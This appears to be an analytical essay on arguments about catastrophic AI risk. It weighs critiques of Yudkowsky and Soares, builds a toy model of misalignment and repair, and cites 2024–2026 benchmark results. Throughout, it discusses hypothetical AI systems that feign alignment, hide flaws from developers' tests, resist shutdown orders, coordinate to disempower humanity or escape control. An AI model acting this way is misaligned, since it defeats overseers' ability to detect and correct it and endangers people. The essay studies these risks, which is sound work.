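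According to one commenter on his exchange with the book's defenders, he had also argued that developers can test models in a wide variety of environments. The commenter doubted that they could test them in the ones that matter. Byrnes's account gives one reason for that doubt, since some of those environments won't exist until a system has invented something. But if systems learn gradually, developers could test them again after each round of inventions.

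Harms agreed with Collier that the book doesn't prove that building superintelligence will certainly kill everyone. He thought it may be easy to predict what a godlike AI with bad goals would do, but not how advanced alignment science will be when someone first builds one. Another defender thought a gradual approach would probably work if people took seriously the engineering problems that the book compares with alignment, such as building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. But the defender complained that most people use gradual progress as an excuse to avoid those problems.

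## The charge that defenders switch between readings

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accused Yudkowsky of confusing two different questions: whether humanity gets only one try at aligning a dangerous AI, and how much people can learn before that try. A commenter on Christiano's post and a reader of Soares's post made similar accusations about other pairs of claims.

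Each of these critics found a real gap in an argument. It is harder to show that anyone was switching between claims.

### One critical try

Christiano writes that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between the claim that "you have to get alignment right on the first 'critical' try" and the claim that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". Christiano agrees with the first claim but not the second.

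The claims are distinct. In Harms's asteroid comparison, engineers get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid but have plenty of experience with spacecraft.

Christiano readily agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also accepts something like the weak reading, since he expects an AI to learn the consequences of its actions more robustly than it learns to be nice. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error first. When he wrote, they already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they couldn't yet meet, and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer.

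He thinks the need to succeed on the critical try is mainly a problem for institutions. People usually fix a technology because its failures force them to. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

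The claim that alignment must work on the first critical try isn't enough to justify a forecast of near-certain doom, because a well-prepared person can succeed on a first attempt. If Yudkowsky defended only that claim and based his forecast on it, he would be equivocating. But the charge is hard to support without a passage where he says that people can learn nothing beforehand. Christiano doesn't quote one, and he introduces his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument".

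Christiano's closest example is point 13 of *AGI Ruin*, which he reads as an argument that people won't see many AI problems in advance. For instance, a system might learn to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers, which would hide its other faults. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception early and, once they have solved it, study whatever it was hiding. This is a reasonable reply, but even on his reading, Yudkowsky is talking about many problems, not all of them.

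Yudkowsky and Soares's book is more explicit. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from it that separates the time before an AI can kill everyone from the time after. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", and that those ideas then have to work after the gap on the first attempt. So they accept that people can learn from tests, but they don't expect this to be enough.

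This position is stronger than the claim about the critical try and weaker than the claim that Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky later stated it in a discussion of Christiano's post, writing that people can't solve alignment by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping the results carry over to dangerous ones. He thought guessing the answer would be "impossibly hard" even with some safe practice attempts. He wants humanity to stop and enhance human intelligence before going further.

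He has a separate reason to think practice won't be enough. In *AGI Ruin*, the MIRI list that Christiano was answering, he points out that most neural networks used a component called the sigmoid for decades before researchers discovered and popularized a better one, the ReLU. He expects people to face the first critical try with alignment's equivalent of sigmoids. The example shows that a field can experiment for decades and still miss a simple, robust method, but people built useful networks with sigmoids, so it doesn't show that the inferior method would fail.

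Yudkowsky's doubt that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones is close to the sharp left turn itself. It would be circular to use the sharp left turn to dismiss early experiments and then cite their uselessness as support for it, but that wouldn't be equivocation.

The published texts therefore don't prove Christiano's charge. He says Yudkowsky does this "often", and the two had discussed related questions before, so he may have had conversations in mind. His distinction is still useful for checking any argument that goes straight from "nobody could undo a failure" to "people will fail".

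### Checks and balances between AIs

Christiano makes a second accusation, about proposals for AI systems to keep each other in check, such as having one AI propose a plan while another looks for objections to it. He says Yudkowsky sometimes answers that the AIs will cooperate with each other, and at other times that the activities people can verify and train for won't work as checks.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky needs both answers to be right. If the AIs wouldn't cooperate, people could let them compete. If training can produce an AI that raises compelling objections, people can use that AI whatever the systems' incentives are. An opponent who has to address each answer in turn may not notice that refuting either one would be enough.

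This would be a confusing way to argue, but it wouldn't be equivocation in the textbook sense, because no word changes its meaning and neither answer is a more modest version of the other. Christiano also concedes that he may have misunderstood, and that the relevant part of *AGI Ruin* might be a reply to "random things people say on the internet" rather than to the methods researchers are exploring. He quotes nothing that shows Yudkowsky moving from one answer to the other, so this charge is unproven too.

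### From "hard" to "doomed"

Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, had privately written his own list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, and he compared it with Christiano's in a comment under Christiano's post. One of his disagreements was that Yudkowsky "badly equivocates" between "alignment is hard" and the claim that nobody can solve it within the time available. Marks also accused him of moving from observing that an approach doesn't obviously solve alignment to claiming that the approach is "doomed".

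Yudkowsky has a good answer to the charge as it applies to alignment as a whole. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for human science with 100 years and unlimited retries. He claims that people are "not on course to solve" them "in practice", which is a strong claim but weaker than impossibility, because people could still change course.

He also argues for the time limit separately. In point 4 of the MIRI list, he says that the chips used for AI are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it. This reason doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, so he isn't stretching "hard" to mean "impossible in time".

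His later phrase "impossibly hard" is closer to what Marks accused him of saying. It is compatible with his earlier statement in *AGI Ruin* because there he imagines unlimited retries, while in the later comment he imagines only safe attempts with weak systems. But someone who saw just one of these statements could easily misjudge his view. In a discussion of one of his interviews, one person thought he had called alignment impossible, and another objected that he had said many times it was merely hard.

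The accusation about particular approaches is better supported. Christiano argues in his post that Yudkowsky generalizes from pessimism about solving problems easily to pessimism about solving them at all. One example is MIRI's failed search for a formula for corrigibility, which Christiano considers poor evidence that corrigibility is "unworkable". He thinks MIRI would probably also fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

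A critic can show that the current version of a plan fails by finding one serious flaw, but to show that the plan is doomed, the critic has to rule out every version that later researchers might design. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is appropriately open-minded about the many ways future AI systems might cause trouble, but not open-minded enough about the ways future humans might make a plan work.

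If Yudkowsky calls an approach doomed only because an early attempt failed, his claim is stronger than his evidence supports. This is more of a hasty generalization than an equivocation, though a phrase like "doesn't work" makes the mistake easy because it can mean either "hasn't worked so far" or "can't work". Yudkowsky could strengthen his argument by appealing to the time limit, since a method that needs 30 years of refinement might be useless if people have only five. He would then need to estimate how long each approach would take.

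Yudkowsky replied to Marks's comment but didn't address the accusation. He asked why Marks had kept the list private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public. One reason Marks gave was that turning his notes into a proper post would have taken too much work. This may also be why he gave no examples.

### "By default" for apes and for AI

The argument about chess players and nuclear physicists was part of a longer exchange under Soares's post. The critic was a reader, and the defender was Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI. Bensinger had written some of the post's text and published it on Soares's behalf.

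The reader objected that natural selection never attempted alignment, and pointed out that humans hadn't optimized for it either, since they put far more resources into capabilities. The reader asked Soares whether alignment would still do so much worse if those resources were reversed, and how much doom he would still expect. The reader also expected a discontinuity in AI progress, but thought Soares had argued for it poorly.

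Bensinger agreed that reversing the resources would be an incredibly positive development and raise the odds of success "a ton". He said Soares wasn't arguing that people who try to align AI can never make progress. But he didn't accept that lack of effort was the only reason for the gap in humans, since natural selection had been equally short-sighted about their abilities and their motives.

The reader gladly accepted this as a "strong steelman", a better version of the argument than the original. But the reader had understood the post to argue that alignment is hard and that current approaches don't work. The claim that you don't get alignment by default was "a much weaker thesis", and the reader already agreed with it. The reader then asked again about resources. Everyone thought more effort would help, but the reader wanted to know how much, and suspected it might be enough.

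The reader also said that natural selection can't show how hard it would be to stop one intelligence from conquering the rest, because it was not an attempt to do so. Bensinger replied that people already know how to make intelligences that don't conquer the world, such as human beings and GPT-3. He thought the hard part was making an AI that is both aligned and powerful enough to perform a pivotal act. He granted that natural selection doesn't show how hard this is, but said that Soares had used natural selection at that point only to argue against continuous progress.

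The reader didn't see why this made the objection irrelevant, and replied that "by default" means without trying in the case of apes but despite trying in the case of AI. Neither Bensinger nor Soares answered this in the thread.

Soares's wording gives the reader some support, but in a footnote rather than in the sentence the reader quoted. In the quoted sentence, Soares asks why alignment fails "at least by default and in predictable practice", but he is asking about AI, not apes. In the footnote, he observes that clever humans want more accurate beliefs but don't want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. He continues, "So too with other minds, at least by default".

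Stoneham's point that a person can equivocate in a single assertion fits this footnote quite well. Soares means that an AI won't adopt its developers' goals even if they try to instil them, but the reason he gives in the footnote is a case in which nobody tried to instil anything.

But the footnote is only part of his argument, which also relies on the attractor well, the free parameter and the incentive to avoid shutdown. He intends all of these to apply to systems that people have tried to align. He also acknowledges the step that the reader says is missing. He says that to convince a doubter he would have to explain why current proposals still don't look hopeful, but he leaves most of that explanation for another post.

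"By default" could also have the same meaning in both cases if it described any selection for good behaviour that isn't guided by an understanding of what produces it. Natural selection favoured apes that acted as though they cared about spreading their genes, and OpenMind's staff favoured systems that acted as though they accepted shutdown. Bensinger's argument about short-sighted optimization suggests this meaning. If Soares adopted it, he wouldn't be equivocating, but he would still have to show that the two processes are similar enough for us to draw conclusions about one from the other.

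Christiano doubts that they are, because people can shape AI training deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. One reviewer of his post was less confident, and thought the people being bred might learn to game the breeders' measurements.

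Nobody can run this experiment, so Christiano can only guess at the result. Still, a breeding programme that failed would be evidence that alignment fails even when someone is trying to achieve it, which natural selection by itself doesn't provide.

The charge about "by default" is the best supported of the four, but it applies to only one step of Soares's argument. The phrase alone doesn't justify his inference from apes to well-supervised AI systems. His wider argument doesn't depend on that inference, so it might still hold.

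### Whether Bensinger retreated

The "much weaker thesis" was the reader's own summary of Bensinger's defence. The phrase suggests that Bensinger had abandoned the post's bold claim for a safer one, but he didn't say that the weaker thesis was all the post claimed.

Soares also conceded nothing by agreeing that effort would help, because he had said much the same near the beginning of the post. There he calls it "flatly false" that he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level.

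Soares can predict that alignment will fail without new technical solutions and also believe that people could find them. Adding that belief clarifies the conditions of his prediction but doesn't make it less bold under those conditions. Similarly, an engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse unless someone reinforces it doesn't weaken her warning by adding that reinforcing it is possible.

Bensinger's defence falls short of the post's claim because it supports a lag but not predictable failure. The reader's question about resources was in effect about the size of the lag, and "a ton" doesn't answer it. Bensinger would have been switching claims if he had then treated predictable failure as established, but he didn't in this exchange.

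None of these critics uses the term "motte-and-bailey", and the exchange isn't a good example of one. Shackel reserved the term for systematic vacillation, and Bensinger neither retreated from the bold claim nor returned to it later. Soares asserts the bold claim openly, in a post he hoped would bring new researchers to the problem. Another defender has complained that readers mistake the thesis for the modest claim. People who wanted to fall back on the modest claim would have little reason to correct that mistake.

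### Claims that nothing could refute

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar-sounding accusation. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't anticipate today's language models or predict that models this capable would be easy to make friendly. They also say that when such evidence appeared, the two insisted their theories had always been compatible with it.

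Barnett and colleagues offer two explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares might be "reinterpreting their past claims", or the claims might always have been vague enough to fit any observation. Only the first would involve a change of meaning, and Barnett and colleagues don't try to show that it happened. They think the theory is unfalsifiable either way, so their charge is about testability, not equivocation.

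There is some evidence against the charge that defenders reinterpreted the sharp left turn. In a footnote to the 2022 post, Soares wrote that a language model's skill at answering moral questions was not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. He said he was stating this in advance, partly so that he could refer back to it when people later asked him to update. He may have been wrong to discount such evidence, but he was already doing so before it went against him.

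The book might seem to apply a double standard, however. Its online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour that a theory of "alien drives" would predict, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". But Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence about what a model wants. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. They also object that the listed behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person.

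The comparison with the coworker is a little unfair, because companies repeatedly train chatbots to say friendly things, while nobody trained the coworker to provide cookies. Chatbots are therefore likely to make friendly statements whether or not training also gave them friendly goals, so those statements are weak evidence about their goals. Bad behaviour that persists despite the training is stronger evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can weigh the two differently without contradicting themselves, but their list doesn't show that the drives are alien, because a model imitating the worst of human writing might do the same things.

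The other explanation, that the claims were always vague, fits better with what Christiano says about generalization, the subject of the sharp left turn. He calls Yudkowsky "pretty sloppy" there, and says that many of his points are roughly right but too imprecise to support conclusions several steps later. He doesn't accuse him of switching. A commenter who had debated Yudkowsky recalled him saying many times that he found these ideas hard to explain. The commenter thought that someone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found it easier.

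A vague author can easily seem to readers to be switching between meanings. Two readers can each give "generalizes further" a different definite meaning, as Byrnes and his commenter did with "sharp left turn", and anything the author says next is likely to contradict one of those meanings.

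## Which reading the catastrophic conclusion needs

A commenter asked Soares how much of his pessimism depended on a sharp turn, and whether the turn was "a crux" for him, meaning a belief he couldn't give up without rethinking his conclusion. The commenter also asked how much safer humanity would be if people could magically make AI progress as gradual as he wanted.

Soares doesn't seem to have replied. But we can work out part of an answer by listing the premises of the argument for catastrophe and checking which depend on a sudden turn.

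### The argument from each reading

Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in *Philosophy of AI*, discusses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful within the next few thousand years, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise is about generalization. The sharp left turn matters to this argument mainly as a reason to believe the second premise, and how good a reason it is depends on whether it is given the strong or the weak reading.

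The weak reading needs the most help. The premises in bold are claims about misalignment that it does not supply:

1. Developers will build AI systems able to defeat human correction.
2. Alignment tends to carry over less well than capabilities.
3. So those systems will probably be misaligned to some degree.
4. **The misalignment is severe enough that the systems would disempower people if they could.**
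5. **Nobody notices the misalignment and repairs it.**
6. **It persists to the point of no return.**
7. So AI systems will disempower humanity.

Premises 5 and 6 are different claims, because a company could fail to repair a flaw and still escape its consequences. For example, it might withdraw the system because it was losing money, and train a replacement that happened not to have the flaw.

The strong reading supplies more of the argument:

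1. Developers will build a system that crosses the capability threshold.
2. At the threshold, alignment that had worked collapses suddenly and almost certainly.
3. A system whose alignment has collapsed would disempower people if it could.
4. The system can defeat correction by then, or soon enough that nobody has time to repair it.
5. So AI systems will almost certainly disempower humanity.

Only the second premise is the strong reading. The third could be false if the collapse left a system too confused to pursue anything. The fourth could be false if systems became good at generalizing long before they could overpower anyone, since the developers could then switch them off and return to older versions.

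The argument from the intermediate reading doesn't mention speed:

1. Developers will take a system through the change with roughly the present alignment methods.
2. Those methods fail by default, and humans permanently lose the ability to correct the system.
3. The system then acts in ways that are disastrous for people.
4. So, unless someone finds better methods in time, the result is catastrophe.

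Its first premise is a prediction about developers, like Byrnes's prediction that people will waste the time they have. The third premise is needed because a system that resisted correction might still treat people decently.

Only the argument from the strong reading includes a sudden turn, mainly to rule out repair. Repair could also fail because no test reveals the flaw, because developers aren't paying attention, or because the system is too complicated for them to understand. So the catastrophic conclusion needs some reason to think that repair will fail, but the reason doesn't have to be suddenness.

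### A model of repeated failure and repair

An invented example shows how much depends on repair. Suppose an AI system's capability increases in twenty steps. At each step, an aligned system becomes misaligned with probability f = 0.2. The developers then check the system and, if it is misaligned, repair it with probability r.

Let p be the chance that the system is misaligned at the end of one step. There are two ways it could be misaligned when the developers make their next check. It might have been misaligned already, which has probability p, or it might have been aligned and then failed, which has probability (1 − p)f. These add up to f + (1 − f)p. The developers fail to repair a misaligned system with probability 1 − r, so the chance of misalignment at the end of the next step is:

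(1 − r)(f + (1 − f)p)

After enough steps, this chance stops changing, so the expression equals p. Solving for p gives the long-run chance of being misaligned:

p = (1 − r)f / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − f))

| Chance of repair at each step (r) | Long-run chance of being misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 64% |

Twenty steps are enough to get very close to these values. An aligned system fails equally often in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from repair.

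Suppose that the system makes one sudden step and nobody can repair it afterwards. The risk is the chance of failure in that step, which is 20% if f is still 0.2. Gradual change is much safer if r is 0.9 but about three times as dangerous if r is 0.1. The two are equally risky when r is about 0.44. Without repair, a system that goes through twenty steps has a 99% chance of failing at least once, so gradual change helps only if people use the extra time to make repairs.

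This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of gradual change, because a small step should usually break less than a large one. Suppose the twenty steps together carried a 20% risk without repair, the same as the sudden step. Each would then have about a 1.1% chance of causing failure, and even a repair rate of 0.1 would reduce the final risk to about 8%.

On the strong reading, the high risk comes instead from a high probability that alignment fails at the threshold. If that probability is 95% and nobody can repair the failure, the risk is 95%, but if it is 5%, the risk is only 5%, even if the step is just as sudden.

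### Repairs that fail together

In the model, each attempt at repair is independent of the others. Real developers would probably use similar tests and training at every step, so a method that failed once would likely fail again.

Suppose the developers don't know whether their methods are good, with a constant repair rate of 0.9, or bad, with a constant repair rate of 0.1. If both are equally likely, the average repair rate is 0.5. But the risk is 2% if the methods are good and 64% if they are bad, so the overall risk is about 33%, roughly twice the 17% that the model gives for a repair rate of 0.5.

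A hidden flaw is worse, because it can escape every check. Suppose the repair rate is 0.9 for most failures, but the developers' tests cannot detect one failure in twenty. After twenty steps, the risk is about 20% instead of 2%, and nearly all of it comes from hidden flaws. The developers' repair record would still look excellent, because it would not include the failures they had missed.

Some repairs might even create hidden flaws. If developers penalize a system whenever they catch it deceiving them, it might stop or learn to avoid getting caught. Both outcomes would count as successful repairs in the model.

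A long series of small, apparently successful corrections would therefore be less reassuring than the simple formula suggests. Finding the real repair rate would still take evidence about actual systems.

### How severe the misalignment has to be

The model also treats every misaligned system as equally bad. If even a tiny flaw were enough for catastrophe, this would be reasonable, and the weak reading would come close to supplying the severity premise after all. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, disputes an argument that seems to rely on something like this. He reconstructs the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book roughly as follows:

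1. Anything like current techniques will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What such AIs most want is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. Superintelligent AIs with these drives can take over the world and get what they most want.
4. So, if people build superintelligence in this way, it will create a world that is basically worthless by human standards.

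Carlsmith sees an older and more general argument behind this, which assumes only that the AIs' motives are not "exactly right". It relies on the *fragility of value*, the idea that the best possible world according to slightly wrong values might be worthless according to the right ones. For instance, an AI that valued pleasure but not variety might fill the universe with copies of a single pleasant moment.

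Carlsmith admits that the book doesn't state this version as explicitly. He also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the book "does not go very hard" on fragility because current technology is too crude to produce "that kind of close miss". This matters for the charge of equivocation because Yudkowsky expects a large error, rather than a small one that fragility makes fatal. He therefore needs evidence for a large error, which the weak reading doesn't provide.

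Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, but he denies that developers should build one. He distinguishes a *sovereign* AI, which people would trust to run the future without accepting any correction, from one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue. He points out that, on the usual argument, even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over the world, because power is useful for good ends too. So a safe AI needs motives that reliably stop it from seizing power more than it needs perfect values.

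He thinks these motives can be somewhat strange and still work. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second might act oddly in some unusual situation, but it doesn't follow that it would lie in order to take over the world. Similarly, two honest people might disagree about whether some strange hypothetical counts as a lie and still be honest in nearly all the cases they meet.

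Carlsmith compares rejecting rogue actions with recognizing images. Specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool image classifiers, so the classifiers evidently don't recognize cats the way people do. They can still sort ordinary photographs reliably enough, including unfamiliar ones. Sorting also tolerates more error than creating the most catlike picture possible, which pushes the concept of a cat to its extreme. Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like sorting.

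Carlsmith finds another gap in the book's claim that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. Such a drive might give the AI a reason to take over, but the AI might have stronger reasons not to, such as an aversion to the methods involved or to the consequences of failing. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. This may be true of a vastly superior AI, but it is less plausible for one of intermediate ability that people are still watching and restricting.

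Carlsmith says nobody has given a good argument for the *fragility of corrigibility*, the claim that slightly wrong motives would probably lead to a dangerous grab for power even if they produced identical behaviour in every test. That claim, not the fragility of value, would connect a modest failure of generalization to catastrophe.

### Replies to Carlsmith

Carlsmith himself raises the serious difficulty that an AI with a long-term goal and a rule against lying might find a way to seize power without technically lying. Forbidding that method might only lead it to the next one, a problem researchers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*. He also concedes that developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as running a business for several years, and that every restriction on such an AI makes its task harder.

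One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that corrigibility originally meant a property that would prevent this problem. In Carlsmith's version, the AI's planning still works against its restrictions. The reader expected current training to produce only a shell of rules around a planner that pursues results, and this planner might treat an order to stop as one more obstacle to finishing the task. The reader preferred to aim the planner itself at keeping its operators in control, so that it would have no reason to look for a way around them.

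The same reader thought it was a mistake to ask how well good behaviour generalizes. An AI that cared only about reward, like Alex in Cotra's story, would behave well until it could escape its operators' control.

Another reader objected that Carlsmith's plan doesn't deal with the word "anyone" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One careful company might build a safe assistant while another builds something much more dangerous. Carlsmith's answer, in a footnote, assumes that safe superintelligences arrive first. He suggests that people could ask them to help with this problem, and that minimal enforced limits on AI development might be part of the solution.

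I think Carlsmith is right that "strange in some situations" doesn't imply "catastrophic in the situations that matter", so the weak reading doesn't supply the severity premise. But his comparison with image recognition is reassuring only if nothing is searching for the classifier's mistakes. Altered pictures that fool a classifier rarely turn up by chance, but they are easy to find by searching. A capable AI looking for a permitted route to its goal would be searching its own rules in the same way, so even a small gap in them could matter.

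Carlsmith doesn't deny this. His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which might follow instructions about as well as current ones do and help people with alignment research. He still calls it an "extremely scary situation" if alien motives are the default, and he wants people to try very hard not to bet on such AIs behaving safely.

Severity also depends on what an AI would do after taking control. A commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarized one argument that it would show people essentially no kindness. According to that argument, humans became kind through a long series of accidents, so aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, and AIs produced by machine learning have roughly none. The commenter found this unconvincing because it assumes that kindness is a very strange thing to develop. If an AI cared even slightly about people, losing control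 to it might still be terrible, but it wouldn't necessarily mean extinction.

### What irreversibility adds

An earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024), uses the example of drinking from a bottle of water. The first sip is in a sense a critical try, since a person who swallows deadly poison can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries much about this, because the water is very unlikely to contain poison. Knowing that a failure would be irreversible helps us judge how bad it would be but not how likely it is, so the persistence premise can't replace the other two.

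It also doesn't follow that success would take great skill. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their new system is only pretending to be aligned. They might be uncertain about a fact that their competence doesn't affect, such as whether their kind of training ever produces such pretence. If it never does, even a careless team would be safe. Carlsmith still considers taking that kind of chance extremely frightening.

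Irreversibility doesn't rule out learning from smaller failures either. Carlsmith quotes point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. That passage is further evidence against Christiano's charge.

The first critical try could involve more than one AI. Carlsmith points out that a coordinated group of AIs might also be able to disempower humanity, and so might many AIs that each sought power separately over a short or long period.

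He thinks people should ensure that no single AI ever has this ability, for example by spreading power widely and improving defensive technology. Groups of AIs are harder to guard against, because people may need some AIs to police the others. Uncoordinated attempts are easier to handle when they happen far apart in time. People may have fully recovered from one AI's escape if the next comes six months later, but they may not have if it comes within a few days.

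Another reason to doubt that failures and repairs are independent is that one event could prompt many AIs to act at once. A war or natural disaster could give them the same opportunity just when people were least able to respond. One AI's visible rebellion could encourage others to join it. A reader of the essay added that practically any outside event could serve as a signal for many AIs to act together, even if they had never communicated.

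Carlsmith notes that there may be no exact moment when an AI becomes able to take over, only a series of systems with a steadily better chance of succeeding. Getting the first critical try right might not be enough, because more powerful systems could follow. In the repair model, suppose that r is 0.9 for the first fifteen steps but no repair is possible during the last five. The risk is only 2% after fifteen steps but rises to about 68% by the end. Developers could have an almost perfect record and still be in great danger, unless they had learned from the earlier steps how to make failures rarer.

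Another reader of the essay thought that predictions from pure reasoning were basically doomed. Fifty years ago, this reader said, a phone assistant that everyone relied on for directions would have sounded like a system that could easily take control of the world, but nobody now worries that Siri will send everyone the wrong way. By the time AIs could coordinate against humanity, the reader added, people might know enough about how they work not to worry. This is a fair warning against confidence in either direction. But Siri is safe largely because it can't do very much, so we can learn little from it about the motives of more capable systems.

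### Serious risk and near-certainty

An argument can establish a serious risk even if each of its premises is quite doubtful. Suppose an argument for catastrophe needs four claims: that developers build systems able to defeat correction, that those systems are severely misaligned, that nobody repairs them, and that the misalignment lasts to the point of no return. If each claim is 60% likely given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route is about 13%. Most people would consider that an unacceptable risk for a new technology.

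Near-certainty is much harder to reach. Four claims that are each 90% likely give a joint probability of only 66%, and to reach 95%, each has to be almost 99% likely. Near-certainty is just as hard to reach in the repair model. With f = 0.2, the long-run risk is 95% only if the developers repair a misaligned system about 1% of the time.

| Premise | Enough for a serious risk | Needed for near-certainty |
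|---|---|---|
| Severity | Some likely flaws would lead a system to seize power | Nearly every likely flaw would |
| Repair | Developers sometimes miss or mishandle such a flaw | They almost always do |
| Persistence | The flaw might last to the point of no return | Almost nothing removes it first |

The weak reading is compatible with everything in this table but doesn't establish any of it. Someone who accepts the weak reading and finds the middle column plausible has good reason to worry. To justify near-certainty, they would need separate evidence for the right-hand column, beyond evidence that alignment tends to lag.

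Karnofsky takes roughly the first position. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, he says there is a "real and large risk" that AI systems will try to defeat humanity and succeed. He thinks this would be likely without specific countermeasures, but he rejects the view that "we're doomed" if transformative AI comes soon and nobody has worked out how to align it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's side could answer that multiplying premises like this makes catastrophe look like a long chain of unlikely events, when there may be several routes to it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) reasons this way about capabilities, arguing that software could outperform human scientists and engineers through speed, mathematical ability or some other advantage, and that any one of these might be enough. This is a good reason to be more confident in the capability premise,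 but it doesn't make severe misalignment or failed repair any more likely.

A month after his post on the sharp left turn, Soares (2022) extended the reasoning to the whole outcome in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, putting the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argues that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI ruin", correcting people who thought he saw ruin as a narrow possibility. In his view, few paths avoid it, because humanity needs a way to deploy AGI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organizations that can handle such a system safely. His estimate excludes deliberate misuse.

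This could make catastrophe nearly certain even if the sharp left turn is not. As a hypothetical example, if each of the three conditions had an independent 45% chance of being met, humanity would meet all three only 9% of the time. If the technical problem were certain to be solved, the chance of survival would rise to just 20%.

But these conditions probably aren't independent. A civilization competent enough to solve alignment might also be better at running its laboratories and preventing reckless deployment. If the three conditions always held or failed together, the chance of survival would be 45%. Soares wrote in the post on the sharp left turn that sufficient mastery of the technical problems might, in principle, substitute for solving the political ones.

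Soares could consistently remain pessimistic even if someone convinced him that AI would improve gradually, because he might still expect developers to miss the important flaws or the wrong people to deploy the system first. How much his estimate of the risk should fall depends on how much a slower change would help with those problems, which no reading of the sharp left turn establishes.

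## Whether the change is sudden, and whether failures are caught in time

How much a slower change would help depends on how abruptly AI systems improve and how reliably developers find and fix faults in them. Measurements and incidents from 2024 to 2026 provide some evidence on both.

### Steady growth on a broad index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year.

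Epoch also calculated what the next leading model should score if the trend continued. For a model released on 3 September 2026, the trend gave a score of about 165, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch later scored it at 167. This was a fair test because Epoch had fitted the trend beforehand, and it showed Astra to be an ordinary step in that trend. Scores rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra.

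This counts against the strong reading's claim of a sudden change, at least up to Astra's level. It doesn't favour the weak reading over the intermediate one, because both allow gradual growth.

The line was less smooth in 2024. Between June and December, the best score rose from 130 to almost 143. Epoch AI found that models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year, and at that rate the rise would have taken about two years. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the faster pace from April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR. So a new approach to training may bring a quick gain as well as a lasting change of pace. But developers could still retrain and replace the resulting models, so a quick gain in capability need not bring a loss of control.

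### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Progress looks much more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. AI systems play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all the games, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the test in the same way. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". If all AI progress looked like this, the strong reading would be roughly right about how capabilities grow.

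However, one benchmark can jump while general ability climbs steadily. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released two weeks apart in July, almost the same score (161.1 and 161.6). But on ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored only 7.8% with the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, while Opus 5 scored about 30% in ARC Prize's July result. Models with nearly equal general ability can therefore differ almost fourfold on this test. The Opus 5 result also fills part of the gap between March and September.

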